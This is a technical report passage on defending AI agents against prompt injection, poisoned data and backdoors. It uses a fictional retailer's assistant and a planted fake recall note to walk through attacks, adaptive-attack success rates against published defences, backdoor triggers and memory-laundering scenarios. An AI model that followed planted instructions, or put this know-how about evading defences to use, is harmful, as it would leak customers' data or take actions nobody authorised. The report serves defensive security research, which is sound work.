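If a context contains text from several people, a natural reading is that the model keeps only the permissions they all share. If *P* is a person's set of permissions, the assistant in Tom's chat would have *P*(Tom) ∩ *P*(reviewer) after reading a review. It could still access the help pages and product reviews, but no orders.

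Even if the assistant avoided reviews, the strict rule would take away its power to refund Priya's order as soon as it looked the order up. The order includes a delivery note typed by someone at the courier company, who cannot issue refunds. The retailer could hide delivery notes and gift messages from the model, but then the assistant couldn't tell Priya that the driver had left her parcel with a neighbour. David C calls the rule attractively simple but doesn't measure how much useful work it would prevent.

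Surapani and colleagues propose a milder version. An agent can keep reading after it has processed untrusted text, but it needs fresh authorisation to send, pay or change anything. At the retailer, Priya would see the order and the amount on the website and press a button to approve the refund. If the recall note led the agent to try to send Tom's transcript, a similar request would show a stranger's email address.

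Surapani and colleagues warn that people approve requests mechanically when they see too many. The milder rule also lets untrusted text influence what the model reads and writes in the chat. Some designs avoid part of this problem by separating trusted from untrusted text.

### Authorisation after a conversation is summarised

The retailer's ownership check relies on Tom's session, so it works the same way no matter how long he talks. Other systems derive permissions from the user's request. Progent, a research system, uses a model to turn the request into a list of permitted tools and values, and ordinary software then enforces the list. If a user asked about last month's spending, for instance, the list would not allow payments.

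Fei and colleagues showed in banking tests that a summary can change such permissions, and they traced the problem to where software puts the summary. All 1,108 automatic summaries they recorded from Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, appeared in the position of a user message. An authorisation program that reads the latest user message would then treat the summary as the user's own words.

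In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and one transaction contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment. The summary later lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and Progent derives a new list that permits one transfer, to the attacker's account. Progent enforced both lists correctly, but the second came from text the user had not written.

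Fixing the permissions at the first request would prevent this, but agents would complete far fewer of the user's later tasks. In tests without attacks, agents with fixed permissions completed the user's second task in 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when they got new permissions for each request.

Fei and colleagues instead give the summary to the agent, while the authorisation program receives only the user's messages. Software attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives and later copies the message unchanged. Before deriving permissions, it verifies that every message is present, unaltered and in order. If any check fails, it permits no actions. Without the check for missing messages, an attacker might remove one in which the user cancelled a payment.

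The attacker's action succeeded in seven of 40 attacked sessions without this protection. With it, no attack succeeded while the agent read the summary. The agent completed 19 tasks when the software labeled the summary as a tool result, compared with 27 in the original conversation. Most of that drop seems to come from the summary, since the agent completed only 18 tasks with the same summary and no protection.

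On 15 October 2026, OpenAI changed the program that reviews Codex's actions so that it attributes summaries to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues compared their method with their own version of this simpler rule. The simpler rule worked as well inside one running program, but it accepted copied messages from a saved file that the agent could edit. Fei and colleagues tested their method on replayed benchmark sessions and have not yet built it into a commercial product. The method also can't help a user who tells the agent to pay whatever account a notice gives.

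A model can record a message's meaning incorrectly even when the sender is known. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) found that agents' memories can contain permissions nobody gave. A filter kept a permission only if the memory cited messages from someone entitled to grant it, which removed most records with the wrong source. But it did not check whether those messages granted the permission. In tests on 30 of the false records that remained, agents took 58 of 60 unauthorised actions, and none when their memories were accurate. The retailer can avoid this by having its confirmation page write each approval directly to the orders database.

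### Requirements that remain unmet

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and proposed seven requirements for authorising agents. The retailer can meet most of them because it has one agent and controls its own databases:

| Requirement | What the retailer can do | What remains unsolved more widely |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each call to a person | Record the customer with every call | Tracing a call through several companies |
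| Make delegation explicit | Issue a token for one kind of action | Turning a request in ordinary language into exact permissions |
| Narrow authority at each handover | Nothing, as it has no sub-agents | Proving that another company's agent received less authority |
| Limit what combined information reveals | Return only the fields a task needs | Limiting the total use of information across a task |
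| End authority with the task | Use tokens that expire quickly | Stopping every sub-agent and pending call when a user cancels |
| Check every call outside the model | Check ownership and amount | A standard that makes every toolkit do this |
| Keep reliable records | Link log entries and restrict access | Matching different companies' logs without exposing private data |

They rated ten families of existing mechanisms, such as access tokens and sandboxes, against these requirements. Combined information was the only requirement that no family met more than partially. The ratings are the judgement of two of the researchers and cover only the work they reviewed.

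They also assessed three arrangements: an MCP server that uses OAuth, Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform, and an invented workflow between two companies. None narrowed authority when work was handed over, and none limited combined information. On Bedrock, every call goes through a permission check, but the check uses the agent's role and has no record of the person the agent is acting for.

Delegation is hard to make explicit because people describe tasks loosely. If Priya writes "sort out my kettle", she might want a refund, a replacement or a repair. A model could translate her words into permissions, but planted text might cause it to grant itself too many. Surapani and colleagues suggest preapproved templates for common tasks. These would suit a shop whose customers mostly ask about deliveries, returns and refunds, but a general-purpose assistant receives too many kinds of request for anyone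 to write a template for each.

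## How far can injected instructions be blocked or contained?

The retailer's checks can block a refund on a stranger's order, but they don't stop the model from proposing one. Developers can also try to make the model ignore planted instructions, or design the software so that the model can't act on them. Training has made the newest models hard to fool, but attackers who adapt still get past most of the defences developers add around a model. Keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions gives stronger protection, though the assistant then completes fewer tasks.

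### Marking untrusted text

The easiest defences to add change only how software lays out the context. In spotlighting, the software puts markers around text from outside, and the developer instructs the model to treat everything between them as data. In prompt sandwiching, the software repeats the user's request after the outside text, so the model reads Tom's question about noise last, after the recall note.

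Both defences do very well against fixed attacks but usually fail when the attacker can revise its text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do jobs such as paying bills and booking travel while reading tool results that contain planted attacks. The benchmark's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an attacking program that could revise its text succeeded more than 95% of the time against either defence.

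Like the role labels in a context, the markers influence the model but don't guarantee that it will follow them. One successful attack on sandwiching used the same trick as the recall note, presenting the harmful steps as something the agent had to do first. Repeating Tom's question doesn't help if the model treats checking for a recall as a required step before answering.

### Training models to rank instructions

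A model has to learn OpenAI's ranking of sources from examples. Willison (2024) describes the company's original method, which taught the model to consider whether an instruction in low-ranking text supports or conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, rather than to ignore all instructions in such text. This matters for ordinary work, such as when a retailer wants its assistant to pass on a help page's instruction to descale a kettle once a month.

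In March 2026, OpenAI released a training dataset for this purpose, which it introduced in *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026). *IH-Challenge* (2026), the paper on the dataset, reports that training on it raised a model's robustness from 84.1% to 94.1% and brought the model close to the maximum score on a fixed test of prompt injections.

A model can still mistake one source for another. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites evidence that models internally represent text in a user's style as the user's own, even when it appears in a tool result, and that this confusion predicts whether an attack will work. Training a model against one kind of injection can also make it more vulnerable to another. Anthropic taught early versions of Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool results, and those versions became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text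 a user had pasted.

The variety of the training attacks seems to matter as much as their number. Damianakis and Psounis report a finding from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Adding machine-written attacks to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%, because the added attacks clustered on two templates.

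Newer methods therefore produce fresh attacks while the model trains. In Yang, Ou and colleagues' *CoDeL* (2026), an attacking program keeps searching for injections that work on the latest version of the model. This training cut the attack success rate by 88.5%. He and colleagues reward their simulated attacker for varied attacks and teach the model to judge whether each embedded instruction is relevant to the user's task. Across six adaptive attacks, the average success rate was 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on another, and every attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The inventors ran these tests themselves. The recall note would be a hard case for He and colleagues' method, because its author wrote it to look relevant to Tom's question.

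### Screening with classifiers

A classifier is a second model, usually much smaller, that reads each tool result before the agent does and labels it as harmless or as an injection. Another classifier can screen the agent's output. Much of the appeal of classifiers is that a company can add one without changing its main model.

In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the openly published classifier PIGuard blocked every standard AgentDojo attack on every model tested. It also removed so much harmless text that agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, a loss that would lead a shop using it for customer questions to switch it off.

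AI companies report better results for their own safeguards. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment against a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.5. Against the model alone, 8.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.6% with older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. VentureBeat reports that safeguards reduced the success rate of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment from 7.03% to 2.09%. Companies typically combine classifiers with policy checks and requests for confirmation, so these reductions may not be due to classifiers alone.

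Classifiers struggle most with text that would be innocent in another setting. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, one attack that got past a classifier read like a routine note about company procedure. Similarly, because shops sometimes recall kettles, a classifier strict enough to block a fake kettle recall notice would probably also block a genuine safety notice.

### What happens when attackers adapt

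Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. Most of the defences' original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the team chose the kind of attack it thought most likely to work and adapted it to that defence. A program proposed attacks, scored them by how the defended model responded, and used the scores to write better ones. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest.

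Most of the twelve defences failed more than 90% of the time. The results for several defences against injection were:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Changes the layout of the context | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifies text as harmless or malicious | Above 90% |
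| PIGuard | Classifies text as harmless or malicious | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's, and treats a repeated tool call as a sign of injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

AgentDojo's standard attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. In a smaller set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contest participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

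These figures come from tests with a very well-equipped attacker. The team set no tight limit on computing power, and in the tests against classifiers, the attacking program received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger posting kettle reviews would not see those scores. But three of the four classifiers are openly available, so someone who guessed which one the retailer used could practise on their own copy. The tests also used different benchmarks, so the rates cannot be used to rank the defences.

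### Why a fixed test set overstates protection

Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to test an attacker with much less information. Their attacking program receives feedback only on whether an injection succeeded. It has no information about which defence is running or what the user has asked, and it has six rounds to improve each attack. On agents running GPT-4o mini, it raised the success rate against PIGuard from zero to 28.0%, and against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6% to 33.4%.

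Testing against a fixed set of attacks can make a useless defence look effective. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence tested this way on that model would seem nearly perfect. A defence can also learn to detect the wording of published attacks without learning what makes them harmful.

Gaps in coverage have a similar effect, which Damianakis and Psounis express as an inequality. Let *C* be the set of all attack techniques, and *R*(*c*) the share of scenarios in which a model withstands the best attacks of technique *c*. One working technique is enough for an attacker, so the model is only as robust as the lowest *R*(*c*). A test that covers a smaller set of techniques, *S*, measures

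min *R*(*c*) over *S* ≥ min *R*(*c*) over *C*

and overstates robustness unless *S* happens to include the weakest point. The gap can be large even when the attacker adapts. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to concentrate on one particular technique.

A score of zero may also mean that the attacker was too weak to learn anything. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model on progressively tougher targets. Within ten tries, it got through in 45% of cases against one model and 94% against another, neither of which earlier trained attackers had ever beaten.

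A single success rate also hides differences between tasks. Ma and colleagues sorted users' requests by how much they left to outside content. "Change my address", followed by the new address, leaves nothing open, while a request to do everything on an online to-do list lets anyone who can edit the list choose the agent's actions. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the open ones. In an open task, the agent relies on outside content to decide what to do, so the attacker's text can pass as ordinary data. Priya's "sort out my kettle" is closer to the to-do list request.

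The newest models are nonetheless hard to attack, even without added defences. Damianakis and Psounis ran four adaptive attackers against Claude Haiku 5.5, and none succeeded in more than 6.2% of the scenarios, although each could try repeatedly. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were mostly add-ons to weaker models, so a retailer may gain more from a better model than from another filter. But 6.2% of scenarios is still too many for an assistant that the public can keep trying to get refunds from all day.

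### CaMeL

Other designs assume that a model will sometimes follow a planted instruction and prevent it from causing harm when it does. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the guiding principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a harmful action.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. It builds on Simon Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one with tools and one that reads untrusted text. Suppose Tom asks the retailer's assistant to email him a summary of what reviewers say about a kettle's noise.

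1. The planning model reads Tom's request and a list of tools, but no reviews. It writes a short program:

```
reviews = search_reviews("kettle")
summary = reading_model("What do these say about noise?", reviews)
send_email(to=customer_address, text=summary)
```

2. Ordinary software runs the program one line at a time, starting with the review search.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the reviews and writes the summary. The planning model never sees the reviews or the summary. It refers to them only by the names in the program.
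4. The software labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. The summary carries a label showing that it came from reviews, and the address one showing that it came from Tom's account.
5. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with the retailer's policy. It sends the email if the policy lets Tom read the summary and the address comes from his account.

The recall note reaches only the model without tools. That model may well treat the note as true, but the program has no line that looks up an order, and nothing in the note can add one. If a program did take an email address from a review, the label would show where the address came from, and the software would block the email.

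*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. If a reply from the retailer's assistant normally costs 2 pence, CaMeL would raise that to about 5.5 pence.

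The loss may exceed seven percentage points with cheaper models. When Ma and colleagues compared ten defences, CaMeL gave the best overall protection, but on four of their five models it also made more ordinary tasks fail than any other defence. PIGuard made fewer tasks fail on those four models, though still at least a quarter of them.

### What CaMeL does not cover

The reviewer can still influence what Tom reads. A planted review could make the summary describe a noisy kettle as silent, or tell Tom to call a number for his refund. CaMeL controls where values go and which tools run, but it cannot check whether a sentence is true.

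Information can also leak without appearing in any value. Suppose a program downloads an outside web page once for each order Tom has placed. The page's owner receives no order details, but can learn the number of orders by counting the downloads. Security researchers call this a side channel, and CaMeL's inventors demonstrated some against their own system.

The labels work only if someone assigns them correctly at the start. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if Tom pastes in a paragraph from a discount-code website, the planning model reads that paragraph too. For the same reason, CaMeL doesn't stop Colin, who types his lies directly. The retailer needs per-call authorisation to guard against him.

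Some tasks do not fit a design in which the agent plans its actions before reading a document. If a user asks the agent to do whatever the document says, a plan made in advance is either useless or permits so many actions that it protects little.

Researchers have tested this class of defence less thoroughly than marking or classifiers. Rewording an injection broke many other defences, but it is a poor test of CaMeL because CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the wording. An attacker would have to find a mistake in the policy, the labels or the software. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the designs' inventors reported their main results on fixed sets of attacks. The researchers ran an adaptive test on Progent, which derives a list of permitted tool calls from the user's request. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defence, 4.2% with Progent, and 2.6% with Progent when the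 attack was rewritten to target it. The test used one small model and one attack template, and the researchers say the result is consistent with their hypothesis but doesn't establish it.

Damianakis and Psounis tested Progent and two similar systems by replaying, unchanged, attacks that had worked on an undefended model. Between 2.6% and 8.3% of the attacks worked again. An attacker who adapted to each system would probably succeed more often. The defences also lowered agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

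### Six design patterns

CaMeL aims to protect an agent that can do many kinds of task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think reliable security for fully general agents is unlikely with current models, and they recommend building agents for narrower jobs. They describe six patterns:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Little through documents, though a user can still pick the wrong action |
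| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change the values in those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, which software then combines | Falsify the answer for their own document |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text without tools | Falsify what the reading model writes |
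| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that software runs, as in CaMeL | Falsify text that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the query that the message produced |

In one of their worked examples, a furniture retailer's customer service chatbot, they judge the risk from its documents to be low, but only on the assumption that it doesn't search product reviews. The assistant at this report's fictional retailer does search reviews, so it more closely matches another of their examples, a tool that recommends products by reading reviews.

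They suggest map-reduce for that tool, in which a model reads each review separately and can return only fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". The retailer could add "quiet", "noisy" and "noise not mentioned". Ordinary software would count the results, and the assistant would tell Tom that 31 reviewers found the kettle quiet and 9 found it noisy. The recall note could at most add one false vote, which its author could also have done by writing a dishonest review.

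The assistant can't use reviews to answer questions nobody anticipated, such as Tom asking whether the lid is stiff for someone with arthritis when no category covers lids. The retailer could still show him the relevant reviews as plain text on the page, without passing them through the model that has tools.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers who can't rebuild their agents can start by checking which abilities those agents combine. In 2025 Willison used the name "lethal trifecta" for access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch a secret and send it out, and removing any one of the three breaks that sequence.

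Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Until software can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

The last property in Meta's rule is broader than its counterpart in Willison's trifecta, because it includes changes that send no data anywhere. For example, Meta's rule covers a planted note that makes an assistant cancel Tom's order, which the trifecta leaves out because no data leaks.

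The retailer's assistant has all three properties, but the retailer could divide its work between two assistants:

| Assistant | Untrusted text | Private data | Changes or outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present design | Reviews, gift messages, delivery notes | Orders | Refunds and email |
| Product assistant | Reviews | None | None |
| Order assistant | None, if software replaces notes and gift messages with fixed codes | The customer's own orders | Refunds and email |

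The product assistant could still follow the recall note and ask Tom for his order number, but it would have no tool to look up the order or email the result. The order assistant would never read the note. Software could pass it an option the driver had chosen from a list, such as "left with neighbour", but nothing the driver had typed.

When Tom moves from one kind of question to the other, the software has to start a fresh context, because carrying over the conversation about the kettle could bring the planted text with it. Memory causes the same problem across sessions, since a note that an agent saved while reading reviews is still untrusted text when software loads it later.

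The retailer could instead keep one assistant and restrict its outside communication. In Meta's example, a public-facing travel assistant may search the web and use a customer's private details, but a person must confirm every booking or payment, and the assistant may not visit web addresses it has put together itself. The retailer would need a similar restriction on images and links in the chat window, because attackers used image addresses to get data out of Agentforce and Copilot without any email tool.

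Applying the rule takes some judgement about whom to distrust. The retailer has to treat Colin's messages as untrustworthy input, so an order assistant that takes requests from the public arguably has all three properties. It is acceptable only because its tools can't reach any orders but Colin's.

Meta says that following the rule is not sufficient. The rule does not address misinformation in an agent's answers, excessive privileges or the agent's own mistakes. It also assumes that attacks come through what the agent reads during the session. A model with a backdoor could satisfy the rule, with trusted inputs, private data and a full set of tools, and still misbehave when an ordinary file path happened to contain its trigger.

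### Asking a person to approve

Meta allows an agent to have all three properties if a person approves its actions or another reliable check replaces that approval. Approval is attractive because people can notice when a request makes no sense. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices, finds that a software subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing a subscription commits the company to a contract, which is a different job from paying an approved invoice. An employee would probably stop and ask.

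Requiring a person's approval for a step controls only that step. OpenAI warns that if an agent has already read a customer's file, the information may still leave by another permitted route after a person blocks the agent from sending a message.

Who approves an action also matters. Asking Tom to confirm that his transcript should go to an unfamiliar address protects him if he is suspicious, but he may believe the story about a recall. Colin would confirm his own false refund, so asking him offers no protection. An employee could review Colin's claim instead, but if the retailer pays 500 refunds a day and each review takes 30 seconds, the reviews add more than four hours of work a day.

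Most of those 500 requests would be genuine, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests tend to stop reading them, which security engineers call approval fatigue. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers will approve unsafe actions, and Meta mentions users who blindly confirm a warning. Both assume this effect without measuring it, so their work doesn't show how many approvals a day are too many.

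Even a careful reviewer can miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe emails that carry stolen data in invisible characters, and coding agents that add a harmful software package to a program and leave the user to install it. They also note that approving a message is fairly easy on a desktop screen but much harder through a voice assistant.

Ma and colleagues cite research in which agents became much more vulnerable to injection while asking users to clarify ambiguous requests. This is another reason for the retailer to ask for approval on its own web page instead of in the chat.

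OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. For example, "Send this chat, including your home address, to an address that is not on your account?" gives a reviewer much more reason to refuse than "Allow the assistant to use email?"

If the retailer sends transcripts only to the customer's own address, it never has to ask that question. Its employees could then focus on requests that can't be settled by checking a database, such as a refund request with a photo of a cracked kettle from a customer who has claimed four refunds this year.

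## How can poisoned data be kept out, found and removed?

An organisation also has to control who can write to the data its AI uses, look for poison that gets through, and be able to undo the damage, because keeping reviews away from the order tools does not correct a false phone number on the warranty page or remove a backdoor from a model. Controlling who can write is the most dependable of the three, because the tools for finding poison still miss some of it. Removing poison can take minutes if it is in a document, but may require a new model if it is in the training data.

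### Who may write

The fictional retailer can start by listing everything its assistant reads or learns from, and who can change each item. A sensible arrangement might be:

| Data | Who may write | What has to happen before the assistant uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Any registered customer | Software puts them in their own store, which the order assistant can't search |
| Help and warranty pages | A few named editors | A second editor approves each change |
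| Fine-tuning examples | Two engineers | Staff check chats in a holding area before an engineer adds them |
| Assistant's memory | The software around the model | The software records where each entry came from |

OWASP recommends separate areas for outside data, data preparation and training, each open only to the people who work there. It also advises having different people write, review and deploy an agent's instructions and feedback data. If the retailer did this for its warranty page, an attacker with one editor's stolen password could propose a false phone number but couldn't publish it without a second editor's approval.

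Outsiders' contributions can still be useful. If a customer's review explains how to descale the kettle, an editor can test the advice and write a help page about it. The page is the editor's work, and the review stays where it was.

For larger datasets, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries advise organisations to quarantine outside data on isolated systems, scan it for poison and malicious code, and move it to internal systems only after it passes. They added the quarantine advice in a March 2026 revision.

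### Signatures and version history

In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and five other agencies also advise organisations to sign the original version of a dataset digitally and have whoever makes a later change sign that change. The organisation keeps every version in a record that people can add to but not edit. Before each training run, software verifies the record, and if the check fails, engineers stop the run and audit the whole database.

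A simpler check is to compare cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if anyone alters the file. The dataset's publisher lists a hash for each image, and anyone who downloads an image discards it if its hash differs. This prevents the attack in which someone buys an expired domain and replaces the images that a dataset links to.

A matching hash or valid signature doesn't show that the data is true or harmless. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that a hash checks a file only against its source, so it can't reveal changes made before publication. If an honest editor signs a page that lists the wrong phone number, the signature will still be valid.

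Hashes are also little help with data that keeps changing. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can time an edit to be copied before a volunteer removes it. The NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. It suggests copying pages in a random order, or freezing edits long enough for reviewers to check them. Text collected from the open web has no trusted original to compare with, and the NSA describes filtering it as a "best-effort endeavor". It advises organisations that lack the resources to check such data not to use it for now.

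### Finding 250 documents among 100 million

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents, the number that worked in Souly and colleagues' experiments, in a collection of 100 million. If the developer's staff read a random sample of 10,000, the chance that it contains at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 2.5%

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned documents, a reviewer would have to read about 1.2 million documents. At a minute each, that is about 20,000 hours, or ten years of work for one person. The reviewer would also have to recognise the poison, and finding one poisoned document would not reveal the other 249.

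Software can screen the whole collection instead. Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. It would flag 225 of 250 poisoned documents and about 100,000 clean ones. Checking them all by hand would be slow, but the developer could delete them all and lose only 0.1% of the data. The 25 poisoned documents left would probably be too few for the attack to work, since the attack in Souly and colleagues' tests failed with 100. An attacker who expected this filter could still get about 250 documents through by planting 2,500, so screening makes an attack harder even when it can't rule one out.

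OWASP lists several ways to screen training data. Some look for statistically unusual documents. Activation clustering runs the examples through a model and looks for a group that produces a distinctive pattern of internal activity, as examples with the same trigger might. Another method measures whether adding an example makes the model perform worse, which could catch sabotage but would probably miss a backdoor.

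All these methods can remove rare but genuine examples, and an attacker can write poison that resembles normal data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports poisoning that can survive screening. It tested six defences, one of which had a language model read 1,000 examples, list suspicious themes and remove every example that matched. In another version, the screening model instead received a full description of the attack, including its target and the model that had generated the data, though a real defender would rarely know this much.

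### Searching a model for a backdoor

An organisation that can't check the training data can examine the finished model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) illustrates why ordinary tests are not enough. Someone trains a small model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, and the model learns to agree with the user's suggestion whenever that phrase appears.

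Without the trigger phrase, the model still answers about 88% of questions correctly, the same as it would without the backdoor, so a tester would have to guess the phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases. It would be better to examine the parameters that fine-tuning changed, as the paper's title suggests.

Microsoft has built a scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, that works without retraining the model or knowing the trigger or planted behaviour in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produced the same output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the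 scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

A clean scan makes a backdoor less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose one in ten models on a download site had a fixed-output backdoor, and the scanner missed 12% of these backdoors, as in the test. A clean scan would then lower the chance that a model had one from 10% to about 1.3%. The chance would fall by less for kinds of backdoor that the scanner was worse at finding.

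Another method is to monitor the model as it runs with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. A probe can detect that a backdoor is about to take effect without identifying the trigger. On models that researchers had deliberately given backdoors, probes scored above 99% at separating triggered from normal cases, where guessing scores 50%. Probes require access to the model's internal activity, so customers who rent a model through an API can't use them.

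Some detectors need too much computation to use widely. *BackFlush* (2026) notes that most rely on repeated fine-tuning or an exhaustive search for triggers. One method compares versions of a model saved during training, but it treats poison from early in training as normal and misses backdoors added after initial training.

Many tests also give the defender a clean copy of the model for comparison, which a buyer rarely has. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a harder test that doesn't provide a clean copy. It contains about 800 models with backdoors, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and scores each detector on whether it recovers the planted trigger. Until detectors do well on tests like this, an organisation should assume that some backdoors will remain and therefore check its model's tool calls.

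### Limiting the influence of one document

A retrieval system can reduce the effect of a poisoned document without identifying it. The NSA suggests a similar approach for training data collected from the web, where a developer might trust an image's caption only if the two appear together on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites instead of one.

When a model answers from retrieved passages, software can give it one passage at a time and take the most common answer. With five passages and two possible answers, an attacker needs three fakes to win the vote, so a single planted text would usually fail. Voting would not have stopped Zou and colleagues' attack, which planted five texts for each question and could supply all five passages.

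Votes therefore need to come from independent people. The retailer could count one review per customer, and only from customers who bought the kettle. To win a vote of five, an attacker would then need three accounts and three kettles, which would cost 102 pounds at 34 pounds each, unless the attacker returned them for a refund. The retailer could make the attack more expensive by counting 40 reviews instead of five.

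Voting works for questions on which many people have independent evidence, such as whether a kettle is noisy. It doesn't suit the warranty phone number, which correctly appears on only one page, because three reviews with the same wrong number would outvote that page. For facts like this, the software should search only the pages that the responsible staff maintain, or take the number from a database and insert it into the reply without using the model.

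Developers can use voting in training too. OWASP describes splitting the training data at random among several models and ignoring any model whose output differs from the rest. If the data contained 250 poisoned documents and was split among five models, each would receive about 50 of them. But each model would also have less clean data to learn from, and the operator would have to run all five for each answer.

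### Binding a memory to its origin

Memory makes it harder to track who wrote something, because an agent often rewrites what it stores. *When Agents Remember Too Much* observes that agents with long-term memory tend to keep every interaction. An agent could keep less, but it would still need some information from emails and web pages.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, gives the example of a web page with an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever anyone mentions backups. An agent reads the page and saves a note in its own words. Weeks later, its user asks about backups. The agent finds the note, which by then looks like something it worked out for itself, and sends the list.

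Louck calls this laundering and describes three ways it can happen:

- The agent summarises an outsider's text in its own words.
- A trusted tool repeats text that an attacker supplied.
- An attacker plants several entries that seem to confirm one another.

Under Louck's proposal, an entry's authority depends on where it came from, and rewriting can't increase it:

1. When software saves an entry, it records whether the text came from the user, a trusted tool, the agent or an outside source. It decides this from the channel the text arrived through, never from the wording.
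2. Anything the agent or a tool produces from outside text keeps the outside label.
3. Before a payment, a change of settings or an outgoing message, software checks whether an outside entry influenced the important value, such as the recipient's address.
4. If one did, the action needs confirmation of that value from two independent trusted sources, or the user's approval of that exact action. Otherwise the software blocks it.

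Louck defines a defence as safe from laundering if no sequence *τ* of the three kinds of laundering can raise the authority *D*(*x*) that the defence gives to any entry *x*, so that *D*(*τ*(*x*)) ≤ *D*(*x*) for every *x* and *τ*. Louck used a program to check a small model of the system with three memory entries and up to two sessions, and found no violation in any of the 3,270 states it could reach. Louck extends the result to larger memories partly through an argument by hand.

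Louck then compared the rule with other defences on eight models, including GPT-5-chat and Claude Opus 4.1:

| Defence | Success rate of direct attacks | Success rate of laundered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging each entry by its content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing how the agent derived each entry | 0% | 47% |
| Controls like CaMeL's, which assume that memory is clean | 84% | 68% |
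| Louck's origin rule | 0% | 0% |

The origin rule stopped all 192 attempts at each kind of attack, so the true failure rates could be as high as about 2%. It allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. Unconfirmed actions needed the user's approval, which the other defences mostly didn't ask for. Louck also tested a language model that blocked suspicious entries, using different levels of strictness. At the strictest level that still allowed every legitimate action, 25.9% of laundered attacks succeeded, and the model could stop them all only by blocking everything.

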